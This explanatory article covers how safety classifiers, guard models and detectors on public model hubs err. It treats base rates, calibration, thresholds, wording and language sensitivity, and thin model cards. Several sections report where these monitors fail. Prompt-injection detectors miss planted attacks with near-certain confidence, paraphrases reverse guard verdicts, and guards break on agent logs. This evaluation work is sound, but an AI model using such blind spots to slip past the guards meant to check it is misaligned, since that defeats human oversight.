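# Labeling and Withdrawing Unreliable Safety Classifiers and Detectors on Public Model Hubs

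## What safety tools on model hubs are and how their errors are measured

A safety tool is a released machine-learning model built to detect or filter harmful, unwanted or AI-generated content. Forums use these tools to find abusive comments, and companies use them to screen customers' chatbot prompts. Many of the tools are hosted on model hubs, public sites where anyone can publish a model or download one and build it into a product. Every safety tool makes mistakes, and its dependents (the products, programs, studies and derived models that use it) inherit them.

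### What a repository holds

Hugging Face, which runs the best-known hub, counts more than two million models on it. Each model has a repository, a shared folder built on Git, which programmers use to track changes to source code. The hub keeps a history of every change, and each recorded state of the files is called a revision. Users can compare two revisions or go back to an earlier one.

The repository of OpenAI's *privacy-filter*, a model that finds personal data in text, is typical. A 2.8-gigabyte file holds the weights, the numbers that training produced. A three-kilobyte configuration file gives the network's layout, and other small files specify how to split text into pieces the model can read. The repository's history lists eight changes. The hub displays a text file named README.md on the model's page as its model card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a card has a block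 of machine-readable fields at the top, such as license and language, and free text below.

A developer who has installed Hugging Face's Transformers library can load the model with an import and one line of code: `pipeline("token-classification", model="openai/privacy-filter")`. The library downloads the files and returns a working filter, whether or not the developer has opened the card. The line also doesn't name a revision. According to R Documentation's *Downloads files from HuggingFace repositories*, the R language's download client gets "main", the repository's current state, when a request doesn't name a revision. A fresh installation next month may therefore load different files from today's. Developers can prevent this by pinning, which means naming one revision and always loading that one.

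### The main kinds of safety tool

Toxicity classifiers score comments for insults, threats and similar abuse. One community upload, *toxic comment moderator*, takes English text and returns a probability for each label, plus a yes-or-no flag. The flag depends on a threshold, the score above which an output counts as positive. Its publisher advises against automatically removing borderline or LGBTQ-related sentences without human review. Companies publish such classifiers too. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, the moderation firm Unitary said it found that nobody had published the models from a series of public competitions on toxicity detection, so it trained its own to release.

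A guard model judges the prompts sent to a language model, its responses, or both. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, is itself a language model. According to the page *Llama Guard* from Mozilla.ai, which maintains software for running guard models, the software places the conversation in a template that lists 14 categories of hazard. The model then generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories.

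Detectors look for one kind of content. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* looks for attacks on language models, including prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document or web page for a model to read and follow. It labels text benign or malicious. It can read only 512 tokens (words or word fragments) at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer inputs into segments. OpenAI released a detector for AI-written text alongside the largest version of its 2019 language model, GPT-2. OpenAI's privacy filter is also a detector, trained to mark eight kinds of personal data, including names, account numbers and passwords.

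### Downloaded weights and hosted services

Some publishers instead keep the model on their own servers and offer it as a hosted service. Customers send in text and get back a score, but don't receive the weights. The most influential example in toxicity detection is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has run since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It will shut down on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* rules out direct help with migration.

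A host can change the model for all users at once. In *Moderation*, the documentation for its free moderation service, OpenAI says it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that customers who built policies on its scores may need to recalibrate them. This is convenient when an upgrade fixes a fault, but it can also leave a customer's threshold out of date even if the customer changes nothing.

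With downloaded weights, the user rather than the publisher controls the copy. Hugging Face's *Downloading files* describes a local cache that stores the files on the user's machine and an option to use only that copy. The publisher can edit or delete the repository but cannot change or remove downloaded copies. OpenAI also invites developers to fine-tune its privacy filter (train it further on their own data), so a flaw in the original may persist in models that other people publish under other names. Users can test a version that won't change during testing, but they must download any repairs themselves.

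### Measures of error

A tool that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two. It can flag a harmful item or pass a harmless one; it can miss a harmful item or flag a harmless one. Google, in its teaching material for developers, builds the standard measures from these four counts:

- Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the tool flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.
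- Precision is the share of flagged items that were rightly flagged.
- Accuracy is the share of all items, harmful and harmless together, that the tool got right.

For an AI-text detector, "AI-written" replaces "harmful". All four figures hold only at the threshold used to measure them. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms and increase misses.

Recall is calculated from harmful items only, and the false positive rate from harmless items only. Precision is calculated from both, so it depends on how common harmful items are in the tool's input. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, and runs a tool with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

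| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All prompts | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The tool catches 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts. It also flags 9,990 of 999,000 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1%. Only 900 of its 10,890 alarms are therefore correct, a precision of about 8%. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would raise 49,950 false alarms, and precision would fall below 2%.

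*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula. With π for the share of harmful items (the base rate), R for recall and F for the false positive rate:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

By the formula, the service above would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, or roughly one harmless prompt flagged in every 1,100, to reach a precision of even one half.

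A base rate of 0.1% is realistic. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, the tool in the example would have a precision of about 4% and under 1%, respectively. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and accepts some false positives to achieve useful recall.

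Whether 8% precision is bad depends on what the service does with flagged prompts. If it blocks them all, it turns away almost 10,000 legitimate requests a day. If it sends them to a slower and better check, that check has to examine only about 11,000 prompts instead of a million, and harmful prompts are some 80 times more common among them.

### Why one headline figure tells a deployer little

Accuracy does not reflect any of this. The tool in the table is correct about 99.0% of the time, but a program that flags nothing would be correct 99.9% of the time.

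Test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items avoid that problem, but they overstate precision when harmful items are rare in production. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, the same tool would wrongly flag only ten, and its precision would be 99%. In production, its precision would be a twelfth of that.

OpenAI's GPT-2 detector has a reported accuracy of about 95% on a test of 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written samples, which means about 500 errors. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of these were human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written. The share of human texts wrongly flagged could be anywhere from 0%, if every error was a missed machine text, to 10%, if every error was a false alarm. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between, and a teacher checking students' work would need to know it.

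Other summary scores have the same weakness. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports headline scores of 0.987 out of 1 for the first Prompt Guard and 0.998 for the larger version 2 model. Despite this small difference, the old model caught 21.2% of attacks and the new one 97.5% when the false positive rate was held at 1%.

Measured error rates also depend on what the test set contains. The publisher of *prompt guard oss small*, another injection detector, notes that several commonly used test sets contain only attacks and so cannot be used to measure false positives. The detector has 100% precision on one such set of 112 examples, but so would any tool that flagged at least one example, because none of them are harmless.

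Base rates can reverse the ranking of detectors. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, a combination of several image detectors had a false positive rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. At a base rate of 1%, its precision was 0.13, against 0.57 for the single detector, which overturned the practical conclusion drawn from the study's main results. The study recommends deriving the threshold from one's own base rate. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, ask evaluators to report precision for stated base rates.

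Deployers can follow that advice only if the tool has an adjustable score, which guard models built on language models often lack. These models generate a verdict in words, which, as *TWGuard* (2026) notes, amounts to a fixed threshold. To get a score, the study uses the probability that the model gives to the first word of its verdict. Mozilla.ai's software for Llama Guard gives deployers only the verdict.

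When a tool does give a confidence score, the score may be poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match how often the tool is right. Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores against data that were half toxic and half not. Hartmann and colleagues point out that no real body of comments resembles this mix. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that four in five comments with that score on a given forum are toxic.

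### Four meanings of "unreliable"

People call a safety tool unreliable for at least four different reasons, and each calls for a different response.

Some tools perform poorly in every setting. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced a hosted detector that caught 26% of AI-written texts in a deliberately hard English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At these rates, if one essay in ten were AI-written, only about a quarter of the essays it flagged would be AI-written. A warning label does little for such a tool, because there is hardly any use it could be recommended for.

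Other tools do well in-domain, on data like those they were trained on, but badly out-of-domain, so users need to know which data a tool can handle. The privacy filter scores 96% on a public benchmark by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. On a set of specialized tasks, it scored 54% until OpenAI fine-tuned it on a small amount of data from that field, which raised its score to 96%. Guard models can vary even more. Mozilla.ai lists false positive rates of 1.2% and 78.9% for *WildGuard* on two different sets of prompts.

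A tool can also go out of date while its files stay the same, so the date of its last test matters as much as the result. The GPT-2 detector may still recognize GPT-2's writing, but few people now have reason to look for it. The Hugging Face staff who wrote the detector's model card strongly advise against using it as a ChatGPT detector to accuse students of misconduct.

Finally, a publisher may change a tool without telling its users. Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years with no changelog and no way to pin a version. It announced updates only in a group, and said it could not cover all of them there. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labeled toxic. The ranking of 37 language models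 on a toxicity benchmark also changed. Perspective may have improved, since abusive language changes, but the harm came from comparing scores from two versions as if they came from the same one.

### Deprecation, retraction and removal

Publishers who want users to stop relying on a tool can take three steps. One is deprecation, which means advising against further use while leaving the files available. Meta deprecated *Prompt Guard 86M* when it released Prompt Guard 2 and told developers to migrate. The hub's record still marks the older model as active and lists 4,494,080 downloads.

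Retraction is a public statement that people should no longer rely on a tool's claimed performance. The tool's files may stay online or be removed. In July 2023, OpenAI withdrew its AI-text classifier, citing its "low rate of accuracy." This was not quite a retraction, because OpenAI had published the low accuracy figures on the day of release and did not withdraw them.

Removal means that the hub no longer serves the files. The equivalent for a hosted service is closure. New users can no longer get the tool, but copies already on other machines keep working. Users can't learn about a tool's errors from its removal alone. Jigsaw attributes the end of Perspective to advances in AI and falling demand, so the many researchers who used it can't tell from that explanation whether their old results were sound. Nor will they be able to check by rerunning the scores after the closure. Hartmann and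 colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that some of that work can still be checked. A publisher of downloadable weights can avoid this problem for researchers by retracting the claims and leaving the files up, but anyone who loads the model with a single line of code may never see the retraction notice.

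## How guard models and detectors fail outside their tests

A publisher's test results describe a tool's errors on one dataset. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested many released guard models on other datasets and found failures that an overall score would not have predicted. Results from different publishers are also hard to compare. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, says there is no common standard for evaluating guard models.

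### Fourteen guard models on the same samples

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open models on 79,331 English samples from four public data sets. The samples covered eight kinds of harm, including violence, threats, hate speech and self-harm, and 54.7% counted as harmful. The table shows eight of the models, with false positive rates calculated from the study's other figures.

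| Model | Parameters (billions) | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4 | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| DuoGuard | 0.5 | 63.6% | 76.1% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |
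| MetaHateBERT | 0.11 | 15.8% | 65.4% | 10% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider missed harm worse than false alarms. But the models with the highest recall also flagged the most harmless text. Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison from July 2026, gives a formula for weighing the two errors:

cost = (1 − π)F + πλM

If 1% of items are harmful, Qwen3Guard is a better choice than Llama Guard 4 only when missing a harmful item is worse than about 69 false alarms.

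The labels in the test set also affect these figures. All the harmless samples and 73% of the harmful ones come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of texts with scores from Perspective API. Harsh and colleagues counted a text as harmful if its highest score was above 0.5. Nearly four in five of the "harmless" texts scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so many were borderline. The false positive rates would probably be lower on everyday text. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the samples from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, but only 22% of the harmful ones from RealToxicityPrompts. Some of these "misses" may occur because Llama Guard 4 and Perspective classify toxicity differently.

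Qwen3Guard can output "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and it ranked first only because the study counted "controversial" as unsafe. Had the study counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall would have been 46.8%, putting it tenth.

Recall also varies widely by type of harm, which the overall figure does not show. On average, the 14 models caught 78% of self-harm content but only 43% of threats. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, caught 92% of profanity and 19% of violence. A narrow policy sometimes causes these gaps. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and a larger version of the model missed 50.2% of harmful items in Hu's comparison.

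The correlation between recall and the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.21, too weak to distinguish from chance with 14 models (p = 0.48). Harsh and colleagues describe the relationship as inverse at one point, but their coefficient is slightly positive. Their comparison also can't isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in training data and policy. Within a single family of guards, *TRACE* (2026) found that larger models consistently detected more, while *UniGuard* (2026) found only marginal gains from replacing a 0.6-billion-parameter model with one of 4 or 8 billion. A larger model may therefore be better within a family, but parameter count helps little in choosing between models from different publishers.

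A guard model's score also depends on the policy text used in the test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard judges content against a policy that its user supplies. The 20-billion-parameter version had a recall of 25% in the table above. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark built around policies for African languages, reports an F1 score of 97.3 out of 100 for the same model on its English baseline. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports an accuracy of 43.6% for the model on an internal test with multiple policies. All three figures can be correct, but they are hard to interpret without knowing the policy and data used in each test.

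### Public benchmarks and unseen prompts

Some guards do well on public benchmarks and badly on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones, a gap of 57.2 percentage points. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap, falling 6.5 points from 56.2% to 49.7%.

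The 57-point gap may have arisen because public prompts leaked into the guards' training data, or because the new prompts were harder or different in style. Young couldn't determine which. Young also wrote the unseen set with particular weaknesses in mind. The set is small, but its margin of error is 8.2 points either way, so sampling error alone can't explain the gap.

The small gaps may also be misleading, because all but ten of the unseen prompts were harmful, which favors any guard that flags readily. The two guards with the smallest gaps, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B, wrongly flagged about 35% of harmless prompts. Young recommends ranking guards by how well they generalize, but a guard that flagged everything would rank highly on that measure alone.

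Young also found that Nemotron Safety answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict in 13.6% of cases, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. Recall and precision don't measure this failure. A product that expects "safe" or "unsafe" needs a rule for such output.

Guards can fail just as badly when the format of the input changes. *StepGuard* (2026) tested chat guards on logs of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools. Across three benchmarks of complete logs, Qwen3Guard 8B had an average F1 score of 19.1 and Llama Guard 3 8B averaged 15.7.

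### Confidence scores and calibration error

Many deployers use a tool's confidence to decide which cases to send to a person. This works only if the tool is well calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, an evaluator sorts the tool's verdicts into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. In each bin, the evaluator takes the difference between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, then averages these differences, weighted by bin size:

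ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

For each bin b, n_b is the number of verdicts, acc_b the share that were correct and conf_b their average confidence. N is the total number of verdicts. Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 (0.80) | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 (0.70) | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 (0.60) | 0.05 |

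The error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Researchers often multiply it by 100, giving 10.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports it for 12 released guards and the paper's own, LLaDA-Guard, on seven data sets. The figures below are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Model | Average | Best data set | Worst data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 1.9 | 16.0 |
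| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 2.5 | 26.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 2.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 3.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 3.2 | 26.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 19.8 | 6.4 | 42.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8 | 3.3 | 65.4 |

In these tests, calibration depends more on the data set than on the guard. Granite Guardian 2B has the worst average calibration, but on its best data set it is about as well calibrated as Qwen3Guard. Its worst result is on PHTest, where it flagged 72% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

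A tool can have a low calibration error and still be unsafe to rely on. Of the five chat models that Hu ranked as moderators, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest error but missed the most harmful content, 54%. Hu also reduced the error of six chat models by a factor of 2.8 to 6 through temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's scores by one fitted number. This changed none of the models' verdicts, so they missed as much harmful content as before.

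The average can also hide serious errors on rare items. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three prompt-injection detectors, two of them versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. On a data set of 60 documents with harmful instructions planted in them and 778 harmless ones, Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the 60 attacks. The attacks made up 7% of the documents, so they could add at most 0.07 to the overall figure. When the three detectors missed attacks, their average confidence that the text was harmless was at least 99%, so sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not have caught many of the missed attacks.

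### Why a threshold fails on new data

To target a false positive rate of 5%, a deployer can score a sample of harmless items and choose the threshold that 5% of them exceed. The rate will hold on other data only if harmless items there receive similar scores, and often they don't. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined detectors that read a chat model's internal activity. Thresholds set on curated prompts missed their false-positive target on real users' prompts in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. For one detector, the actual rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%. The curated prompts had scored lower than real users' prompts, so the threshold was too low. Thresholds transferred better between two collections of real users' prompts.

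Other studies found that a threshold set on one subject or benchmark can produce more false positives on another. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), a threshold set for 5% false positives in one of 20 domains produced a median rate of 7% in the others, but at least 26% in the worst 5% of cases. For image safety, *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports an average false-positive rate of 5.1% on the benchmark used to set the threshold and 19.5% on another.

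A new threshold fixes only some of these failures. If the scores have all shifted but harmful items still score higher than harmless ones, the deployer can choose a new threshold from local data. If the tool no longer ranks harmful items above harmless ones, no threshold will separate them. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) found this loss of ranking between two image-and-text benchmarks. The false positive rate rose as high as 79.5%, and no new threshold brought recall near that of a detector trained on the new data.

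Miss rates vary as much as false alarm rates. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag only 1% of harmless texts in one data set, then kept it fixed. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the data. A model's main type of error can also change between data sets. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 35.3% of harmless responses in one data set and missed 3.7% of harmful ones. In another, it wrongly flagged 3.5% and missed 35.6%.

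The common default threshold of 0.5 is not necessarily the best one either. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B had their best F1 scores at thresholds around 0.1.

*Gate AI* (2026), a security vendor's paper, proposes measuring how much the threshold a detector needs varies across data sources. For each source, the evaluator finds the threshold that would give the target false positive rate, then reports the standard deviation of these thresholds around the one in use. If the standard deviation is large, a single threshold won't suit all of the sources.

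### Sensitivity to wording

A guard model can classify two responses differently even when they mean much the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a guard assigned the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but assigned "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, low enough to count as unsafe.

Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase chatbot responses and tested six guard models on the results. At least one paraphrase reversed the original verdict for less than 1% of the responses that a guard had confidently rated safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the guard. The higher figures are less reliable, since values such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses were confidently rated unsafe. The same language model also checked that the paraphrases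 kept the original meaning, and it may have missed some that didn't.

Unfamiliar styles caused more false alarms. When the paraphrases imitated legal language, Shakespeare or pirates, Granite Guardian reversed 18.9% of its confident "safe" verdicts, up from 0.06%. Extra training on ordinary paraphrases made the guards more consistent overall but raised the 18.9% figure to 26.9%.

Lek and colleagues suggest that guards flag harmless prompts because of how they are trained. Most learn to predict only a one-word verdict, so training rewards any clue that separates safe examples from unsafe ones, including alarming words such as "kill" in "How to kill a mosquito." WildGuard flagged 23% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, and *Exstill* (2026), whose publisher makes a competing guard, reports rates of 17.8% to 29.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard.

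The text around a response can also change a guard's verdict. Lek and colleagues paired 250 safe responses first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked guards to judge only the response. Qwen3Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points with the unsafe prompt. The rate rose by less than one point for NemoGuard, which has a separate template for judging responses. The instructions given to a guard can also affect its accuracy. Across seven templates, Young measured accuracies between 48.6% and 69.3% for ShieldGemma 2B, while Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy varied by only one point.

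### Languages and dialects

A guard's results in English don't reliably predict its results in other languages. In *UbuntuGuard*, every family of guards scored highest in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages on pairs of hateful and harmless sentences with similar wording. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two sentences apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

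False positive rates alone can make a tool seem to work best in the language it handles worst. A tool that works poorly in a language may flag almost nothing in it, producing few false alarms but many misses. Sabadin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report both false positives and misses for each language.

A model card that lists a language gives little indication of how well the model handles that language's dialects. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which classifiers labeled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Part of the bias came from the training data's annotators, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its probable dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image-generation prompts on five dialects of English. One filter wrongly flagged harmless prompts in dialect, while OpenAI's moderation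 service missed harmful ones.

*TWGuard* makes a similar point about regional varieties of Chinese, as does *LionGuard 2* (2025) about Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The LionGuard 2 classifier, built for Singapore, outperformed general moderation systems across 17 data sets.

Some of these gaps are closing. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test on 13 recent chat models and found that those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were now about as safe in languages with little training data as in those with plenty. But the test measured chat models' responses, so it doesn't show that guard models have improved in the same way.

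### What a label needs to state

To warn users of these failures, a label would need at least the following facts:

- Version: the exact revision tested, with the template and any policy text. Lek and colleagues call their worst-calibrated model Granite Guardian 3.0 in the results but 3.1 in the description of the setup, so readers can't be sure which one performed so badly.
- Test data: the name and size of each data set, who or what labeled it, and any overlap with the training data. At least one set should be new to the tool.
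- Error rates: the false positive rate and the share of harmful items missed, at a stated threshold and separately for each data set, with the number of items behind each figure.
- Calibration: the calibration error for harmful and harmless items separately, if the tool gives a confidence score.
- Languages: both error rates for every language and dialect tested, and a plain statement that others are untested.
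- Known blind spots: kinds of harm outside the tool's policy, and formats it handles badly, such as agent logs.
- Date: when the publisher last ran the tests, which may be long after the model's release.

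## What model cards record and what they leave out

The model card is the obvious place for a publisher to tell users about a tool's error rates and blind spots. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the format in 2019, basing it on nutrition labels for food and datasheets for electronic components. Each released model would come with a short, standardized document covering its intended uses, measured performance and limitations. Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, which built model cards into its hub.

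### The template and the machine-readable fields

In 2022, Mitchell and two co-authors published Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*, an updated template, and a tool for writing cards without programming. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* explains what belongs in each section of a card. "Out-of-Scope Use" is for foreseeable misuse, including uses for which the model won't work. "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" is for known or foreseeable problems and recommendations for dealing with them.

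The evaluation section should ideally break results down by task, domain and population subgroup. For a toxicity classifier, this would mean reporting errors separately for each dialect. However, Hugging Face notes that publishers mostly use the section for overall benchmark scores. The template doesn't ask for the date of a test or the threshold used.

For model cards, Hugging Face recommends that a developer describe the technical limitations and that a "sociotechnic", such as a lawyer, ethicist or sociologist, describe bias and risks. One person may fill both roles, and someone who uploads a classifier without a team has to.

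The model card template marks several parts as optional, such as the assessment of societal impact. It does not mark the limitations section as optional, but publishers can still delete that section, leave it blank or upload a model with no card at all.

Hugging Face documents machine-readable fields for language, license, training data, task, base model and test results, among others, but none for limitations or intended use. The hub uses several of these fields as search filters, so a developer can search for a text classifier with a certain license but can't filter out those whose publishers advise against using them to moderate comments in dialect. A publisher could enter a tool's recall as a test result, but Hugging Face's example of such an entry gives only the task, data set, metric, value and source, without a threshold.

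Publishers can add one tag, `not-for-all-audiences`, that makes visitors click through a warning before they can view the card. The documentation describes no equivalent for a model that performs badly.

### Which sections publishers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers classified the cards' contents by searching section titles and text for keywords.

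| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81.0% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

Publishers described how they had trained a model far more often than how it might fail. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, after adjusting for the type of model. The researchers may have somewhat undercounted evaluation results, because they removed tables from the cards before analyzing the text, and test results often appear in tables. A separate study of 159,000 models, summarized in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found information about bias for 18% of them.

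Even a completed limitations section may do little to help a deployer choose a threshold or predict errors. In the top 100 cards, 89% of these sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not intended for production. A disclaimer may discourage risky use, but a deployer can't learn from it how often the model is wrong. Liang and colleagues also found that evaluation sections tended to give one overall score instead of separate results for particular groups.

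Publishers may neglect limitations because they are hard to write about. According to Liang and colleagues, a small Hugging Face user study found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. There may also be little demand for information about limitations. Asked what they wanted to know about a model, three participants mentioned its task, two its training, and two how to run it. Bias and limitations seem to have come up only once, although there were too few answers to establish what most users want.

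### The experiment of adding cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card changes a model's downloads. They chose 42 of the 5,000 most-downloaded models, each with no card or a card of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of November 7, 2022, and 16 the week after.

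For each batch, the researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload. They then compared the change with that of 92 similar models that hadn't received new cards. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any rise or fall that affects both groups equally:

effect = change in models with new cards − change in comparison models

In the first batch, downloads rose 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison models, so there was no sign of a benefit. In the second batch, downloads rose 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) for the models with new cards and did not change significantly for the comparison models.

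Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the holiday fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, and it would also have affected the comparison models. The batches had only 26 and 16 models, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference between them. The experiment is some evidence that a detailed card can attract users, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many.

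It also does not show that users read the limitations or changed what they did with a model. A good card for an unreliable safety tool might well reduce downloads, and that could be the right outcome.

### Placeholder text and copied warnings

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) searched the 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. Such sections appeared in 64,116 cards (14%), down from 17% in the 2022 collection.

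Most of these sections contained no information about risks. In 52,983 of them, the publisher had left the template's placeholder request for information in place. Others only referred to another card. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, contained information about risks. *RiskRAG* (2025) uses the same collection to estimate that about 86% of cards mention no risks. The figure is about 98% if placeholder text doesn't count as a mention.

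The decline since 2022 was therefore much steeper than a fall from 17% to 14%. In the earlier collection, Rao and colleagues found only 367 risk sections without real information. At least 13% of all cards therefore had real information about risks, or 16% using the higher of the paper's two totals for 2022. Hugging Face's updated template may be part of the reason, since it includes a limitations heading even if publishers write nothing under it. Rao and colleagues suspect that reused text is another cause, because many newer models are fine-tuned from older ones and their publishers may keep the original wording.

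Of the 64,116 sections, 96% were exact duplicates. A copied warning may be correct, but fine-tuning can remove old errors or introduce new ones, so the publisher needs to test the new model before repeating the warning.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract individual risks from the remaining text and checked its output against human annotations. Some risks were specific enough for a deployer to test on their own data, such as problems with texts longer than 128 tokens. Others amounted to little more than "makes mistakes".

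### Deeper readings and newer surveys

Grading a card's content avoids some of the problems with searching for headings. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated the coverage of 11 subjects in 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and about 60% out-of-scope use, though often superficially.

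These percentages are much higher than those from the large surveys, but they don't show that cards have improved. The 100 cards covered a range of model types and sizes, and the paper doesn't describe a random selection. Publishers used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. This finding is more useful for interpreting other surveys, because a program that looks for a few standard headings will miss some of what publishers have written.

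*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) focused on the 500 most-downloaded foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) as of January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% had what the study calls "safety-specific fields", so most popular foundation models have documents with some safety-related language.

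Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections of model cards often rely on general disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content." These disclaimers don't describe a test procedure, an observed failure or the conditions under which the model's safeguards weaken. The paper doesn't count how many cards have this problem.

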